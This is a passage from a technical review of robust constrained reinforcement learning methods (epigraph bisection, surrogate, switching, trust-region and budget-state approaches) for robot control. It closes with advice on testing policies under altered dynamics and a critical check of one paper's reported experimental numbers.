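The three policies from the surrogate example have objective and constraint costs of (30, 26), (50, 19) and (45, 20.5), and the constraint threshold is 20. At a cap of 50, their excesses are 6, 0 and 0.5, so the second policy meets the cap. At a cap of 49, the excesses are 6, 1 and 0.5, so no policy meets it. The search therefore converges to 50 and returns the second policy, the only feasible one. The surrogate needed a scale above 100 to select that policy. With $H=100$, eleven halvings shrink the search interval to about 0.05.

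Step 2 takes the most computation. Like the surrogate's algorithm, it works on the larger of the two terms in every update and keeps the best policy, but it moves the action probabilities a short distance against the gradient instead of using exponential updates. Near the minimum the two terms are usually almost equal, and the gradient jumps between a direction that helps the objective and one that helps the constraint without shrinking, so only very short steps can bring the policy close to the minimum. Kitamura and colleagues use steps of order $\varepsilon^2$ and of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates, so ten times the accuracy takes 10,000 times as many updates. For a finite list of models, their count of arithmetic operations also contains the factor $H^{14}$, which is $10^{28}$ at $H=100$.

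The inner loop also needs cost estimates with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$, which requires averaging about $1/\varepsilon^4$ simulator samples. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, therefore put the total at at least order $1/\varepsilon^8$ for both the epigraph method and the surrogate with an unknown margin.

Noise can also make the bisection return a worse policy. Suppose a robot has only one state, walks carefully with probability $x$, and has an objective cost of $10x$ and a constraint cost of $1-x$, with a threshold of 0.5. The best policy has $x=0.5$ and an objective cost of 5. At a cap $b_0$, the smallest excess is $(5-b_0)/11$. If the evaluator overestimates both costs by 0.1, this excess looks positive until the cap reaches 6.1, so the search returns $x=0.6$, with an objective cost of 6. The evaluation error of 0.1 leads to a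 loss of 1.0 because lowering the constraint cost by one unit raises the objective cost by ten. Kitamura and colleagues state an error bound for the bisection that would allow a loss of only about 0.2 here: twice the sum of the training and evaluation errors, plus the length of the last interval.

Their bound holds again if the search accepts a cap whenever the computed excess is at most the sum of the two errors, instead of at most zero. The search then never rejects a cap that a feasible policy can meet, but the returned policy may violate the constraint by up to twice that sum. An engineer who needs strict feasibility can subtract this amount from the threshold beforehand.

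### When the inner loop gets stuck

The method's guarantee depended on the claim that the excess has no local minima apart from the global one, which the erratum withdraws. At a policy where two models are equally bad, a descent method may follow any weighted average of their gradients. The proof treated the smallest such average as if it were the smaller of the two gradients. But if one gradient is 1 and the other is −1, each has size 1 while their average is 0, so descent can stop at a policy that is not stationary for either model alone.

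*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* gives an example with two ordinary states, one costly state and $\gamma=0.9$. In the first model, the first action always leads to state 1, while the second action leads from state 1 to the costly state but keeps the robot in state 2. The second model swaps the two ordinary states. A robot that always takes the first action is safe in both models, and its cost of 0.1 comes only from runs that begin in the costly state. A robot that always takes the second action has a cost of 0.505. If it takes the first action slightly more often in one of the ordinary states, its cost falls slightly in one model and rises by more in the other. Every small change therefore makes the worst case worse, and descent that starts from this policy with a small step size $\eta$ keeps all action probabilities within $3\eta$ of their starting values.

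This example has one cost and two models. As with the Lagrangian, a constrained problem can produce the same conflict even with an (s,a)-rectangular set. The paper proves that descent reaches the global minimum, even with several competing costs, if each policy has a unique worst transition model and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The epigraph method therefore keeps its guarantee for ordinary constrained MDPs. For robust constrained MDPs with any number of constraints, even minimising the excess to within 0.48 is NP-hard at $\gamma=0.99$.

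An inner loop that gets stuck always overestimates the excess, so the bisection raises the cap. The search then ends with a feasible policy whose cost is higher than necessary, or with no feasible policy. Restarting the inner loop from a few different policies before rejecting a cap is a reasonable precaution, though it multiplies the running time of an already slow method.

### Switching between the costs

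CRPO, which Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan introduced in 2021 for problems with a single model, needs neither a scale nor a cap. In each round, the update reduces the constraint cost if that cost exceeds the threshold by more than a tolerance $\delta$, and otherwise reduces the objective cost. With a threshold of 1.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the update would reduce the constraint cost of a walking policy if that cost were 1.15, but would reduce the objective cost if it were 1.105. The surrogate switches in much the same way, with $J_0/\lambda$ as its tolerance.

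Near the threshold this rule tends to alternate between the two costs, and CRPO keeps no record of the best policy it has passed. Ma and colleagues add such a record in their robust version, rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO). It stores a target $d_0$ for the objective. Stated for costs, each round computes both worst-case costs and then does one of three things:

- If the constraint cost is above $b+\delta$, it takes a natural policy gradient step on the constraint.
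- If the constraint is satisfied within the tolerance but the objective cost is above $d_0+\delta$, it takes such a step on the objective.
- If both are within the tolerance, it saves the policy as the current output and sets $d_0$ to the policy's objective cost.

As printed, the last case changes the target but not the policy. With exact values, the policy's cost would equal the new target in the next round, so it would again be within the tolerance and the policy would never change. An implementation therefore has to take an objective step after saving, as CRPO does. It should also keep the lower of the old and new targets, because otherwise the target can rise by as much as $\delta$ each time.

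The convergence theorem assumes that evaluation is accurate and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability under its worst model. After $T$ updates, the gap to the best feasible policy is then of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term of order $c$, where $c$ is the diameter of the uncertainty set. This diameter is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two models in the set for the same state and action. The permitted violation also includes a term of order $c$. Apart from these order-$c$ terms, reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates with $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples each, or $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples in total, far fewer than the epigraph method needs.

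The first version of the paper lacked the term in $c$. Its proof compared the current policy with the best one through advantages, the differences between an action's cost and the policy's average cost in the same state. The proof replaced one distribution of states with another using an inequality that holds only if the terms have the right sign, but advantages can have either sign. The error was discovered during the public review, and Ma and colleagues thank Toshinori Kitamura and Arnob Ghosh, a co-author of the surrogate method, for comments that helped correct it. The same underlying difficulty led Ganguly and colleagues to assume transition dominance.

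No amount of training removes the remaining error, which can be large. A total variation distance of 0.003 was enough to raise the walking robot's cost from 0 to 22.9 when it could fall and stay down. Ma and colleagues also concede that an algorithm that solves the ordinary constrained problem, such as CRPO, should satisfy the same kind of bound. This is because, if all models in the set are close to the simulator, a policy that is nearly optimal in the simulator is also nearly optimal in the worst case, up to an error of order $c$. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer robust switching to ordinary switching, and the evidence for it is experimental.

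In the first of these, an agent had to cross a grid of 4 by 6 cells. A short path led past hazardous blocks and a longer one avoided them. Each collision with a block or the boundary added a cost of 1, and the discounted total had to stay below 0.2. Moves always succeeded in the training simulator, but any move could slip in the test. CRPO learned the short path, while RRPO learned the long one. In the second, an underpowered car had to climb out of a valley without exceeding a speed of 0.06, and the test raised gravity by 20%, from 0.0025 to 0.003. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal in the unchanged simulator, but under the higher gravity RRPO accumulated much less cost from speeding than CRPO did.

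Both tests compare a robust method with a non-robust one, so they show the value of worst-case evaluation but provide little evidence about switching itself. A third test, on the simulated robot HalfCheetah with a limit on energy use, is more informative because all its methods were robust. A policy gradient without the constraint ran fastest but used too much energy. Among the methods that kept to the limit, RRPO scored higher than a primal-dual method. Ma and colleagues also compared RRPO with a version of CRPO that uses robust values, and the reward of RRPO's output policy varied much less. Part of this difference arises because CRPO picks its output at random from the policies it has visited. Saving the best policy instead would remove that part without changing the training.

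### Trust regions

Switching limits the constraint violation of the policy it returns. Someone who keeps training a robot in service also needs to know how each update can affect the violation. Sun and colleagues address this in robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) with a trust region, which limits the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one to $\delta$.

It builds on a bound for the difference between two robust values. Let $\pi$ be the old policy, $\pi'$ the new one, and $P'$ the worst model for $\pi'$. The old policy's worst-case cost is at least its cost under $P'$, and so

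$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi',P')-J(\pi,P').$$

The right side compares two policies under a single model, for which a bound already exists. With $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ for the advantage of the old policy under $P'$, it gives

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\le\;H\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}A(s,a)+2\gamma H\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)(s)}\Big],$$

where $s$ follows the old policy's visits under $P'$ and $\epsilon$ is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. The first term is the improvement that the advantages predict. The second corrects for the new policy visiting different states.

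The bound is hard to use directly because $P'$ depends on the policy that the algorithm is still looking for. Sun and colleagues replace it with the worst model for the current policy. Each update first runs two separate gradient searches over transition probabilities, one for the worst model for the objective and one for the worst model for the constraint. The algorithm then finds the policy with the best predicted objective inside the trust region. If that policy's predicted constraint cost is too high, the algorithm projects it onto the closest policy, measured by KL divergence, with an acceptable predicted cost. Splitting the update this way avoids a problem with earlier trust-region methods, which imposed the trust region and the cost limit at once and could have no solution when the current policy was already infeasible.

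For neural networks, the method approximates both costs by linear functions of the parameters and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. Let $g$ and $h$ be the gradients of the objective and constraint cost, $F$ the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, and $v=J_1-b$ the current violation, which is negative if there is slack. The change in the parameters then has a closed form:

$$u=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\,F^{-1}g,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}-\theta=u-\max\Big\{\frac{h^\top u+v}{h^\top F^{-1}h},\,0\Big\}F^{-1}h .$$

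As an example with two parameters, let $F$ be the identity matrix, $g=(-1,0)$, $h=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\delta=0.005$. The improvement step is $u=(0.1,0)$, which raises the constraint cost by 0.06. If the current cost is 1.07 and the threshold is 1.1, the predicted cost is 1.13, which exceeds the threshold by 0.03. The projection changes the step to $(0.082,-0.024)$. This lowers the predicted constraint cost to 1.1, and the objective cost falls by 0.082 instead of 0.1.

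The projection problem as printed omits the factor $H$ that converts an average advantage into a change in discounted cost, although an earlier formula in the same paper includes it. Without this factor, a policy with a slack of 0.05 could pass the projection despite a predicted cost increase of 5 at $\gamma=0.99$. Implementations should restore the factor.

The guarantee for a single update limits the damage without promising progress. If the current policy is feasible, the next one can violate the constraint by at most

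$$\epsilon_P+HM\,(3L+2\gamma H\epsilon)\sqrt{\delta/2},\qquad L=\sqrt{A}\,H^2.$$

Here $\epsilon_P$ is the error in finding the worst model, $M\ge1$ measures how much visits to a state can differ between models, and $A$ in the formula for $L$ is the number of actions. A similar expression bounds how much the objective can worsen. For $H=100$ and ten actions, the part with $L$ alone exceeds 200,000 at $\delta=0.001$, although no discounted cost can exceed 100. Reducing that part to 0.05 would require a $\delta$ of about $6\times10^{-17}$.

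Most of this looseness comes from constants, but the term with $L$ also reflects a real weakness. When the policy changes, the worst model can switch, say from the heavy load to the slippery floor. The resulting prediction error can be proportional to the size of the step, as is the improvement the step was meant to bring. A smaller trust region shrinks both together, so it doesn't make the prediction reliable at a policy where two models are equally bad. Recomputing the worst-case constraint cost after the update, and returning to the old policy if it is too high, gives better protection than the formula.

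Sun and colleagues compared RCPO with a projection method that ignores model errors and with robust value iteration, which ignores the constraint. They used KL sets and three small problems, with five runs for each. In a gambling problem and on a slippery frozen lake, only RCPO satisfied the constraint, and in the gambling problem it did so throughout training. In the third problem, a chain of states, all three methods satisfied the constraint, but the projection method settled on a worse policy. In the larger Point Gather task, a simulated robot collects some objects under a safety constraint. With Gaussian noise in the environment, RCPO earned much more reward than two non-robust trust-region methods, and its trained policy satisfied the constraint. None of the comparisons included another method that is both robust and constrained.

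### Policies that remember their budget

All these methods search for a policy that depends only on the current state. For a robust problem with one cost and an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, no other kind of policy can do better than the best of these. Ganguly and Ghosh show that this is no longer guaranteed when the problem has a constraint.

In their example, restated here, each run passes through either a left corridor, which earns an objective reward of 1, or a right corridor, which earns a constraint reward of 1. Each corridor has a nominal probability of 0.5, but the true value may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The run ends at a door, where the controller chooses one of the two rewards and collects 1. The expected constraint reward must be at least 1. A controller that remembers its route can always choose the reward it has not yet received, so it earns exactly 1 of each in every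 run. A controller without memory chooses the constraint reward with some probability $q$. In the worst case, its expected constraint reward from the corridor is only 0.4, so $q$ must be at least 0.6. Its worst-case expected objective reward is then $0.4+0.4=0.8$. If both probabilities were known to be 0.5, it could match the expected rewards of the controller with memory.

The remedy is to add the remaining budget, which is the constraint reward that the run still has to earn, to the state. Ganguly and Ghosh do this in robust constrained value iteration, an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps $E$. It estimates the nominal model by drawing the same number of next states from the simulator for every step, state and action. Then it works backwards from the last step. For each combination of state and budget, it computes the worst-case objective and constraint rewards of every action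 and solves a small linear program for the best mixture of actions that still meets the budget. If no mixture can meet the budget, the algorithm maximises the objective alone.

For total variation and chi-squared sets, their theorems bound both the loss and the violation by $\varepsilon$ after about

$$\frac{S\,A\,E^5}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The exponent of $\varepsilon$ is the same as for robust problems without a constraint. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula still gives $10^{14}$. For KL sets the count also grows with $1/(\rho\zeta)^2$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the simulator. If both are 0.01, this factor is $10^8$.

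The linear program is stricter than the original constraint. It requires the expected total to meet the threshold from every state that the run reaches, while the original constraint only requires this on average across runs. Suppose that the model is exact, that both corridors are equally likely, and that the right one now gives a constraint reward of 2 and the left one nothing. A controller that always picks the objective reward at the door satisfies the constraint on average and earns an objective reward of 1. The algorithm picks the constraint reward after the left corridor, so it earns an average of only 0.5. The bound on the loss therefore seems to hold only in comparison with policies that meet the stricter requirement. For a safety limit, the stricter version may still be preferable, since it doesn't offset one run's shortfall with another run's surplus.

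The budget requires more memory and computing time but no extra samples, because one estimate of the dynamics serves all budget levels. Ganguly and Ghosh propose a spacing of $\varepsilon/E$, which gives $2E^2/\varepsilon$ levels between $-E$ and $E$ (the paper prints $2E/\varepsilon$). That is 20,000 levels for the example above, and 400 million combinations with two constraints. In tests with KL sets on a small river-crossing problem, the algorithm reached the same objective value as the surrogate's policy gradient and robust CRPO in fewer iterations. An iteration involves different work in each algorithm, so fewer iterations may not mean less computing time. On randomly generated problems, the algorithm met the constraint most of the time, while the other two did not.

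These sample counts assume a simulator that can start from any state. If a robot learns while it works, one also has to track the regret in the objective and the total constraint violation over all episodes. For a safety limit, this total should include only positive violations, so that safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. Suppose a robot alternates between gaits with constraint costs of 0.7 and 1.5 at a threshold of 1.1. If all violations count, the values of −0.4 and 0.4 cancel and the total returns to zero every two episodes. If only positive violations count, it grows by 0.4 every two episodes.

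### Limiting the worst moment

A discounted sum cannot distinguish one severe event from many harmless ones. Over 100 steps, a robot that always leans by 0.3 degrees and a robot that leans once by 30 degrees have the same undiscounted total, but only the second is likely to fall. A peak-cost constraint limits the expected maximum instead:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t}\,c_1(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b.$$

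With a cost of 1 for a stumble and 0 otherwise, the expected peak is the probability of stumbling at least once. Over 100 steps, this probability for the walking robot is $1-0.99^{100}=0.63$ in the simulator and 0.73 on the slippery floor. The threshold must therefore lie between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.05 would require a much more careful gait than the original constraint.

The ordinary Bellman update adds costs, so it doesn't apply to a maximum. As with the budget, the solution is to add a number to the state, in this case the highest cost so far, $m$. After each step, $m$ becomes the larger of its current value and the new cost. The constraint value is $m$ at the end of the run, and worst-case values can be computed by working backwards. Ganguly and Ghosh describe a similar method for limiting the probability that a run misses its budget. In both cases, a rectangular set on the larger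 state allows the worst model to depend on the history of the run, so the computed value may be somewhat too pessimistic. The surrogate, the epigraph method and switching can all use such a value in place of $J_1$, although their convergence theorems assume a discounted sum.

### Which method to use

For a small problem with a reliable evaluator, the surrogate with a margin is a sensible first choice, and the epigraph method is useful if no value of $\lambda$ works well. If the evaluator is noisy, switching is easier to manage because its tolerance can be set larger than the noise. For example, with a tolerance of 0.02 and an evaluation error of at most 0.01, training against a threshold of 1.07 instead of 1.1 makes every saved policy feasible. A trust region suits large networks and robots whose behavior must not change abruptly between updates. The budget method is worth the memory it needs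 when a run has a fixed length and one constraint, and when later actions can compensate for earlier costs.

| Method | State space | Evaluator noise | Strict feasibility | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with margin | Small in theory; large with a neural critic | Constraint cost must be accurate to about $\varepsilon/\lambda$ | Yes, if the margin exceeds the remaining violation | One training run, slow on the objective when $\lambda$ is large |
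| Epigraph | Small | Very sensitive: accuracy of order $\varepsilon^2$, and errors can shift the cap | Yes, if the computed excess is below zero by more than the evaluation error | About ten training runs, each of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates |
| Switching (RRPO) | Small or large | Tolerates errors smaller than $\delta$ | Only after tightening the threshold by $\delta$ plus the evaluation error | One training run with simple updates |
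| Trust region (RCPO) | Large or continuous | Depends on finding both worst models | Approximate, so check after every update | Two searches for a worst model per update |
| Budget in the state | Small, preferably one constraint | Needs many samples for every state and action | Up to $\varepsilon$, so tighten the threshold | One backward pass, multiplied by the number of budget levels |

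## Testing a trained policy under changed dynamics

All of these methods return a policy and a computed worst-case cost. That cost is only as reliable as the evaluator and the uncertainty set used to compute it. An engineer can check both without risking a real robot by running the trained policy in simulators whose dynamics differ from the training simulator's.

### A test procedure

The engineer first chooses which changes to test. For the walking robot, these might be lower friction, a heavier load, weaker motors and a delay between command and torque. The distance between each altered simulator and the original should be measured in the same way as for the uncertainty set. This is impossible for some changes, such as a motor delay, which makes the next state also depend on the previous command. No transition model over the robot's original states can describe that dependence. The test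 should include such changes because the worst-case calculation leaves them out.

Next comes a sweep from the unchanged simulator to the edge of the uncertainty set and beyond. Suppose the threshold is 1.1 and the evaluator computes a worst case of 1.09 for the robust policy. The measured constraint costs might then look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Friction | Distance from the simulator | Non-robust policy | Robust policy |
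|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.5ρ | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.0ρ | 1.34 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 1.6ρ | 1.60 | 1.21 |

The non-robust policy violates the constraint at half the radius. The robust policy's cost stays below 1.09 up to the full radius, as it should. If its cost had been 1.15 at a friction of 0.6, either the evaluator or the measured distance would be wrong. The training gives no guarantee at a friction of 0.4, so a cost of 1.21 there is not a fault in the method. The size of the cost still matters, because a gradual rise beyond the radius is less dangerous than a jump to 20 when the robot starts to fall.

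A sweep over one parameter can miss harmful combinations, such as a moderately slippery floor with an off-centre load. Random draws can miss them too if they are rare. If 5% of the combinations break the constraint, 59 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one, but if only 0.1% do, it takes 2,995 draws. A directed search is more efficient. The engineer can hold the policy fixed and train one opponent to raise the constraint cost and another to raise the objective cost, since the two worst cases may differ. The highest cost found is a lower bound on the true worst case, and the evaluator's figure should be an upper bound. A wide gap between the two bounds can mean that the search was weak or that the rectangular set contains models that no physical change produces.

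Each measurement also needs enough runs. If the robot stumbles independently with a probability of 0.0104 per step, its discounted cost at $\gamma=0.99$ has a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.72 per run. It takes about 390 runs to show with 95% confidence that the mean is below 1.1. The highest of many noisy averages is usually too high, so the engineer should rerun the worst setting with fresh random numbers before reporting its cost.

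Training is also random, so an average over training runs can hide an unsafe policy. Five runs with worst-case costs of 0.95, 1.00, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.38 average 1.08, which is below the threshold, although one of the five policies is unsafe. A useful report gives all five numbers. Averaging over starting states can likewise hide a state from which the policy is unsafe. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the surrogate objective with a limit on the expected peak cost, trains the policy with PPO, and requires the limit to hold from the worst starting state in a given set.

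The last step is to compare the robust policy with two non-robust ones. The first is trained with the same algorithm but a radius of zero, and it shows whether the changed dynamics are hard enough to matter, as they were in the grid test of Ma and colleagues. The second is trained against a lower threshold, say 0.9 instead of 1.1, to test whether the robust policy does better only because it is more conservative everywhere. If this second policy has the same objective cost and the same worst-case constraint cost as the robust policy, the worst-case calculation has achieved no more than a fixed margin would. If the robust policy was trained with random noise in the simulator, the non-robust policies need the same noise.

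### Benchmark suites

Ready-made tasks make such comparisons easier to repeat. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists several older suites for safe reinforcement learning. AI Safety Gridworlds contains small tabular problems. Safety Gym, which runs on MuJoCo, has continuous control tasks of varying difficulty and includes some constrained algorithms as baselines. Bullet Safety Gym offers more robots and tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a more recent, unified benchmark. These suites focus on safety rather than model errors, so an engineer may have to add the changed dynamics.

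*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall et al., 2021) combines constraints with simulated disturbances to the control inputs, the state measurements and the robot's inertial properties. The disturbances are repeatable, so two policies can be tested under the same ones, which usually makes the difference between their costs less noisy. The suite also provides the equations of motion in symbolic form, so methods from control theory can be compared too.

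*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest of these suites for robustness. It has more than sixty tasks, including safety tasks, and can disrupt the observed state, the reward, the action and the environment. Gu, Shi and colleagues object that studies often test a policy against a single type of uncertainty in an environment built for that study. They found significant deficiencies in every standard and robust algorithm they tested. Disrupting the environment is the most direct test of a policy trained against a set of transition models. False observations are a different kind of error, because they make the robot act on a state it is not in. A policy can fail on them without contradicting its worst-case guarantee.

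### The surrogate method on four small problems

Ganguly and colleagues compared their surrogate method with the epigraph method on four small problems, using KL sets. They also included a variant of the surrogate method that replaces the natural policy gradient step with a projected gradient step, as in the epigraph method.

In the first problem, river-swim, a swimmer moves between six islands by choosing to swim left or right. From a middle island, swimming right moves the swimmer forward one island with probability 0.3, leaves them in place with probability 0.6 and carries them back one island with probability 0.1. The far bank gives a reward of 1 per step, but its whirlpools incur a constraint cost of 0.9.

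The second problem, Garnet, has 15 states, 20 actions and randomly generated transitions. Its constraint sets a minimum on a second reward. The third is a frozen lake, a 4 by 4 grid with hazards in random places. In the fourth, a garbage-collecting robot moves through a city of 4 by 4 blocks, and a random 40% of the blocks are hazardous at any time.

The table shows the reward and constraint cost of the best policy from each method. A higher reward is better, and the constraint cost must stay at or below the limit. For Garnet, the sign of the second reward is reversed, so a cost of −98.7 satisfies a limit of −90.

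| Problem (limit) | Surrogate, natural gradient | Surrogate, projected gradient | Epigraph, γ = 0.9 | Epigraph, γ = 0.99 | Epigraph, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River-swim (42.5) | 102.1 / 42.2 | 120.3 / 43.1 | 127.2 / 44.8 | 121.2 / 48.1 | 123.4 / 46.4 |
| Garnet (−90) | 208.1 / −98.7 | 102.6 / −96.5 | 100.3 / −112.4 | 100.6 / −108.3 | 102.4 / −110.2 |
| Frozen lake (52.5) | 109.2 / 39.2 | 61.4 / 53.1 | 62.3 / 53.7 | 60.3 / 57.7 | 66.3 / 51.7 |
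| Garbage (52.5) | 172.2 / 22.1 | 161.2 / 49.2 | 131.2 / 52.0 | 142.5 / 55.6 | 138.1 / 54.1 |

In river-swim, only the surrogate method with natural gradient steps satisfies the constraint. The other policies earn more reward but violate it. In the other three problems, this method satisfies the constraint and earns the highest reward. In Garnet, it earns about twice as much as the others.

These three problems are less informative than river-swim about the trade-off between reward and safety. On the frozen lake, for example, the winning policy has a slack of 13.3. If it is the best feasible policy, the earlier argument about slack usually implies that the constraint does not reduce the achievable reward at all. If it is not the best, it could probably have earned more reward by using the slack. Either way, the result shows better optimisation of the reward rather than a better balance between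 reward and safety at the constraint limit.

Comparing the two surrogate variants should show what the natural gradient step contributes, but they did not always use the same scale $\lambda$. The natural gradient version used 50 throughout, whereas the parameter lists give the projected version 10 in river-swim and 15 in Garnet. A smaller $\lambda$ permits a larger violation, which might explain the projected version's cost of 43.1 in river-swim. On the frozen lake and in the garbage problem, both versions used 50 and the natural gradient version still achieved more reward at a lower cost, so these two results are better evidence for the natural gradient step. Ganguly and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ in river-swim and found that larger values lower both the reward and the constraint cost, as the theory predicts.

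The surrogate method was also faster than the epigraph method. In river-swim, it took 49 seconds, against 191 for the epigraph method at $\gamma=0.9$, 229 at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 300 at $\gamma=0.995$. In Garnet, it took 78 seconds, against 390 to 653 for the epigraph method. In the other two problems, it was two to four times as fast.

The surrogate method has only one time per problem, and its parameter lists give $\gamma=0.99$, so its 49 seconds in river-swim should probably be compared with the epigraph method's 229 seconds, which is 4.7 times as long. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the binary search. But the epigraph method ran ten search steps with 100 policy updates each, and the surrogate method also made 1,000 updates in total. The extra time must therefore come from slower updates or from work outside them, and part of it may depend on the implementation.

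None of the four comparisons includes a non-robust policy or a separate test in altered simulators. The costs appear to come from the same robust evaluator that guided training. For small problems this can be the most demanding test available, because a correct evaluator finds the worst model in the whole set, but it cannot reveal an error in the evaluator. An independently written second evaluator would be a better check than more training runs.

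### Do the numbers fit together?

Anyone who wants to build on such results can check a good deal with simple arithmetic, starting with the constraint limits. The results for river-swim use a limit of 42.5, but the parameter list gives 42. The surrogate's cost of 42.2 satisfies the first limit and violates the second. The frozen lake has limits of 52.5 and 55, and the garbage problem has limits of 52.5 and 60. With a limit of 60, every policy for the garbage problem is feasible, including the epigraph policies that the accompanying text describes as violating the constraint.

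In river-swim no step earns more than 1, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted reward cannot exceed 100, but all five reported rewards do. The same cap applies to the frozen lake, where one value exceeds it, and to the garbage problem, where all five do. The epigraph results at $\gamma=0.9$ are further off, because the cap is 10 and the reported reward in river-swim is 127.2. Perhaps the discount factors in the column headings describe only the training, and the reported values are undiscounted totals over a fixed number of steps.

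That would not explain the river-swim results, though. With the printed rewards and costs, the island next to the far bank has the lowest cost per unit of reward, earning 0.1 at a cost of 0.08. Any policy therefore has a constraint cost of at least 0.8 times its reward, with or without discounting. Taking separate worst cases for reward and cost can only increase this ratio, since it lowers the reward and raises the cost. A reward of 102.1 therefore requires a cost of at least 81.7, but the reported cost is 42.2. The experiments may have used rewards or costs that differ from the printed ones, or scaled the two results differently.

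The evaluator needs a similar check, because its pseudocode fixes the temperature at the radius, $C_{KL}$, instead of searching for it as in the derivation. In river-swim this constant is 0.1. If one next state has a future cost 1 higher than another, the weighting multiplies its relative odds by $e^{1/0.1}$, or about 22,000. Suppose the swimmer is on a middle island and tries to go left. In the simulator, the swimmer moves right with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.6. If the island to the right has a future cost 1 higher than the current island, and the island to the left has a lower cost than the current one, the evaluator raises the probability of moving right to 0.9997.

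Under such a model, the swimmer moves towards the far bank almost regardless of the policy, and staying there has a total cost of about 90. That is hard to reconcile with the reported worst case of 42.2, so the code may well use the search from the derivation. The sign in the exponent, as printed, also gives more weight to next states with high values, which is the worst case for a cost but the best case for a reward.

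Some smaller discrepancies look like misprints. On the frozen lake, for example, the printed probabilities for "right" usually move the agent left, and the parameter list counts 15 states in a grid of 16. None of these discrepancies proves the experiments were wrong, because a table can be out of date while the program is correct. Before reporting them as errors, it is worth reading the latest version of the paper and running its published code, which would show the thresholds, discount factor and temperature used in the experiments. Until that is done, the ranking in river-swim is weaker evidence than its precise numbers make it appear.

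### Balancing a pole

Ganguly and colleagues' only test with a continuous state space uses CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The controller receives a reward of 1 per step for up to 500 steps, and the run ends early if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. The test adds a limit of 200 on the constraint cost.

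The constrained actor-critic has one critic for the reward and another for the constraint cost, both evaluated from a fixed starting state. Each round updates the critic for the larger term of the surrogate, with the IPM penalty included in that critic's target, and then updates the actor. A second version updates the actor with a natural policy gradient.

After training, Ganguly and colleagues tested all methods with noise between 0 and 0.04 added to each next state. The last column of the table shows the average cost divided by the average reward, which is approximately the cost per step.

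| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Training time (s) | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic without robustness | 495.2 | 294.6 | 6,816 | 0.59 |
| Robust actor-critic | 494.8 | 177.8 | 5,976 | 0.36 |
| Robust actor-critic, natural gradient | 495.0 | 198.0 | 7,175 | 0.40 |
| Robust switching | 488.1 | 213.5 | 4,276 | 0.44 |
| Epigraph | 114.8 | 53.8 | 24,029 | 0.47 |

All methods except the epigraph method had performed similarly during training, but they differed in the test. The two robust actor-critics met the limit with nearly the same reward as the non-robust one, and the IPM penalty had no clear effect on training time. Robust switching exceeded the limit by 13.5. Part of this excess may be intentional, since switching permits violations up to its tolerance.

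The epigraph policy has by far the lowest total cost, but its runs lasted only about 115 steps. Its cost per step is higher than that of the other robust methods, and at the same rate a run of 495 steps would accumulate a cost of 232, above the limit. The low total is therefore probably due to early failure rather than safe control. When episodes can end early, test results should include episode length as well as cost, because otherwise a robot that falls over at once may look safer than one that completes its route.

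Ganguly and colleagues report that the epigraph method did not converge and conclude that its binary search does not scale to large state spaces. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* also warns that binary search fails when the robust value estimates are noisy. The CartPole result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate the cause. A fairer baseline would use a search that allows for the known evaluation error when it accepts or rejects a cap.

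The natural gradient version's average of 198.0 meets the limit by a margin of only 1%, and the results table doesn't include the spread across training runs. The plain robust actor-critic has a larger margin of 22.2, but results from several seeds are needed to conclude that either version reliably meets the limit.

The noise is also described inconsistently: the set-up gives a range of 0 to 0.1, but the later text gives 0.04 for both the training of the robust methods and the test. The robust methods therefore trained under disturbances that were either larger than those in the test or the same, so the test doesn't go beyond the training conditions in either case. The non-robust actor-critic apparently trained without the noise, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the IPM penalty or from training on noisy transitions. Training a non-robust actor-critic with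 the same noise would separate the two explanations.

The noise is also never negative. With a range of 0 to 0.04, it moves the cart an average of 0.02 metres per step in the same direction, or 10 metres over a full run if the controller doesn't correct for it. The run ends when the cart is 2.4 metres from the centre, so a successful policy has to counteract a steady push. A policy that has learned to do this in one direction might do badly when the push is reversed. Testing noise between −0.04 and 0 would check this, and wider ranges in both directions would show where each policy starts to fail.

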